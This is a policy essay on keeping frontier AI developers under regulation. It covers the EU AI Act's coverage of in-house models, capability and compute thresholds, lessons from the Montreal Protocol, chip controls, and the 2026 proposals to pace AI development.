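Like the EU's crypto rules, its AI Act applies according to where customers are, so it covers providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever those providers are based, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains. The best evidence that this keeps developers under the rules is that no leading developer is known to have withheld a publicly released general-purpose model from Europe since enforcement began in August 2026.

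Similar rules across markets also help keep developers from leaving. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's code, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. A developer that left one of these markets for another would still face much the same work.

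The main objection is that companies can stay in the market and arrange their affairs so the duties don't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this "avoision", a mix of avoidance and evasion, and argues that it may be technically legal under the AI Act while causing the harms the Act is meant to prevent. For a leading developer, the most important form of avoision may be to sell its older models and keep its best one for itself.

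### Can a developer keep its best model in-house?

Developers already use their models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research. A model can also do damage without being released. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

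Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such models. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and adding them turns it into an AI system.
3. According to one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory notes that help courts interpret it, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. The duties for general-purpose models then apply.

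The same recital also supports the other side, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A tool that sorts office email would probably qualify, but a model that helps build the company's next commercial model is much harder to describe as inessential to a product.

A developer could also rely on the Act's exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because it covers only models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. The Act also treats product-oriented research differently. He compares the exemption with the one in the EU's law on chemicals, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Automating a large AI company's research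 seems quite different from that, but no court has decided the question.

If Pistillo's reading is right, a developer that kept a model in-house to escape the Act would give up the revenue from selling it and still have to assess its risks. Delaying release wouldn't help either, because for models the Act covers, the duty to manage systemic risks includes the period before release.

However, a company could restrict the model to staff outside Europe. It could then argue from the words "in the Union" that the Act does not apply, although the Act also covers some systems whose output is used in the EU. American developers would still have to comply with California's SB 53, which explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Any regulator first has to find out that the model exists, which is hard without inspectors inside the company.

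Keeping a model in-house benefits the strongest developers most. A weaker company gains little by withholding a model that its rivals have already surpassed, whereas a leader can use its best model to build a better one. Rules that apply only when a model is sold could therefore keep every company in the market and still fail to cover the most dangerous model.

### Thresholds that spare small developers

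A threshold limits the duties to developers or models above a certain size. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Thresholds spare small companies the fixed costs that would otherwise drive them out first, so lawmakers can write stricter terms without hurting start-ups. The few companies above California's threshold have all stayed so far, though the law's terms are mild.

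But a threshold does not lighten the burden on the strongest developers. It can also miss dangerous models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models could quickly undermine the Act's proxies for risk. CSIS notes that the EU can designate a smaller model directly, which partly remedies this.

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold by what a model can do. Abilities track the danger more closely than computation does, but a developer can only test them once the model exists, whereas it knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before the run starts. A capability threshold therefore depends on good tests and on someone other than the developer being able to run them.

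### How the Montreal Protocol grew stricter and larger

The Montreal Protocol limited several related chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its founders faced the risk that if only some countries cut production, factories elsewhere could take over their customers, a problem AI regulators would recognise.

The treaty dealt with this in two ways. First, it would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. No large country therefore had to make cuts before most of the others had agreed to. Second, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the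 restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.

A treaty's terms can become much stricter without driving members away. Members of the Montreal Protocol originally agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined.

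It is harder to say how much the trade measures contributed. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Both countries also had ten more years to comply. The threat of losing trade and the offer of money came at about the same time, and either might have failed alone.

Conditions were also unusually favourable:

- A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.
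- The United States had good reason to act whatever others did. Its government estimated that the benefits would be more than a hundred times the costs, and that making the cuts alone would still pay.
- CFCs are physical goods that customs officers can seize. Smuggling was common in the 1990s, but it did not save the industry.
- Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. After 2012 they noticed unexpected emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China.

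AI meets the first condition only in part. Few companies can build leading models, but none has a safer substitute that would earn as much as a more capable model. Governments disagree about the size of the danger, anyone who has a model's weights can send them abroad as a file, and air sampling can't detect a secret training run.

The treaty also faced a problem similar to the in-house one. Its members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer couldn't tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. It would be just as hard to tell from a finished AI model whether an unregulated model had helped to build it.

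### Commitments that wait for rivals

A developer could similarly promise to accept strict terms once enough of its rivals do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that its rivals would carry on, and a conditional promise addresses that concern. This corresponds to the fall in d in the table above.

The Montreal Protocol is still the best evidence for conditional terms, because the AI versions have yet to bind anyone. Anthropic's conditional commitments let Anthropic decide whether its rivals have done enough, whereas the treaty used a number that anyone could check. An AI agreement could do the same, for instance by taking effect only once companies with two thirds of the computing power used for leading models have signed, so that a dozen weak signatories couldn't trigger it.

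The main objection is that a holdout can keep the terms from taking effect. Lowering the trigger solves this but may leave the strongest developer outside, where it gains from everyone else's delay. There are already potential holdouts. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Meta and the chip designer Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed.

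Penalties on outsiders are meant to discourage defection. Port inspections do this in shipping, since a ship registered in a country with lax rules still has to pass them. For AI, the obvious penalty is to exclude a developer from the markets of all participating countries. The companies with the most sales there would lose the most. But China or the United States could retaliate on behalf of an excluded company, and its customers might object too. A threat to exclude a leading developer is credible only if participating countries are willing to do without its models.

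### Controlling chips

Governments could also refuse advanced chips to any developer that rejects the terms. Chips are the part of AI that most resembles CFCs, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. The American government has already used its power over chips for other purposes, but no developer has yet accepted safety terms to keep its supply. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closest to this approach. According to CSIS, it would have put duties on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers.

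Existing export controls also differ from the Montreal Protocol, which let countries avoid its trade restrictions by meeting its limits. A Chinese developer can't get the restricted chips by adopting better safeguards, so the controls may slow it down but give it no reason to accept safety terms. The controls also haven't kept Chinese developers far behind. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, though the lead might have been smaller without the controls. A new export rule also wouldn't cover chips that a developer already owns.

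### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

By late 2026 many people at the leading companies were asking for terms that would bind all of those companies. The first large public request was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,134 employees had signed when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total later reached 1,171, and the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

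The letter's signers argue that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies gave up nothing by signing. The letter is still useful evidence about motives, because the people who build the strongest models say the obstacle is their rivals' freedom to continue, not the strictness of the terms.

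Amodei went further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements. Parekh's summary adds the details:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not just before release.
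- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and the government could block its release or its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safety and security could not go ahead.

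The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh also reports that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, a clear change from the bill that Anthropic circulated in October. The plan would close much of the in-house gap by regulating training and internal use. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

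Anthropic has begun a milder version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 shows roughly how much longer Anthropic says it would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

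Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay, but only if safety research can make good use of it.

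OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's sequel. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards worked. Parekh points out that OpenAI's leaders named no waiting period and no one to enforce the limits. A rival deciding whether to slow down would learn more from Amodei's version, because it could at least see what would happen if it didn't.

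The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants an agreement among governments. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

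Common baselines would leave developers with fewer lenient countries to move to. But Guterres has not proposed a penalty for countries that stay out, and nearly every leading developer is in the United States or China. If either country refused to join, the framework could have more than 190 members and still leave out many of the models it was meant to cover.

### Who would write the rules?

VandeHei and Allen's column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want regulation to block new competitors.

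The plan covers only companies near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden a small start-up directly. The charge that it protects large companies is more plausible when a smaller company is about to catch up. That company might have to stop at a capability threshold until its safeguards were good enough, while the established companies kept selling models that had already passed. On the other hand, the waiting period would mostly slow down whoever had the strongest model. Meta's leadership would also probably like the plan more if it simply protected large companies.

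Others fear that the companies would make the rules too weak. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The record of American state bills gives this worry some support. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

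Both objections could be right, since a rule can be expensive for newcomers and easy for the companies that designed it. Excluding the companies altogether would be difficult because they know most about their own models. A better safeguard is to let them give evidence but leave the thresholds, the tests and the choice of evaluators to a public agency.

Agreements between rivals also raise a problem with competition law, because companies that jointly decide to release products more slowly look like a cartel. An opinion piece in The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), makes this complaint. A law imposing the delay would avoid the problem, but it would need political support. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*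 reports that the White House is considering another route, which is to give legal force to the voluntary accord the companies signed in September.

### What works on weights that are already public?

Most of these rules depend on a developer that still controls its model, so they do much less once the weights are public.

| Rule | Closed model | Weights already released |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access duties | A regulator can block sales or order changes | They reach businesses that sell access to the model, but not private copies |
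| Thresholds | They identify which developers must comply | They don't restrict people who hold copies |
| Conditional commitments | Developers can delay training or release together | Developers can hold back the next model but can't recall this one |
| Penalties on outsiders | The developer loses customers | They can reach hosts and large companies, but not anonymous users |
| Chip controls | They can slow the training of a successor | They can limit large-scale use and retraining, but small models run on laptops |

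Hosting sites and cloud companies are the most useful remaining control point. CERRE describes them as influential intermediaries that the AI Act "barely contemplates", although they could help regulators monitor risks and share information. They could make a dangerous model harder to find and expensive to run at scale. But they could not recall downloaded copies, so for open-weight models the strictest checks have to come before release. Z.ai had an opportunity for such checks in the two weeks when it withheld the weights of GLM-5.3.
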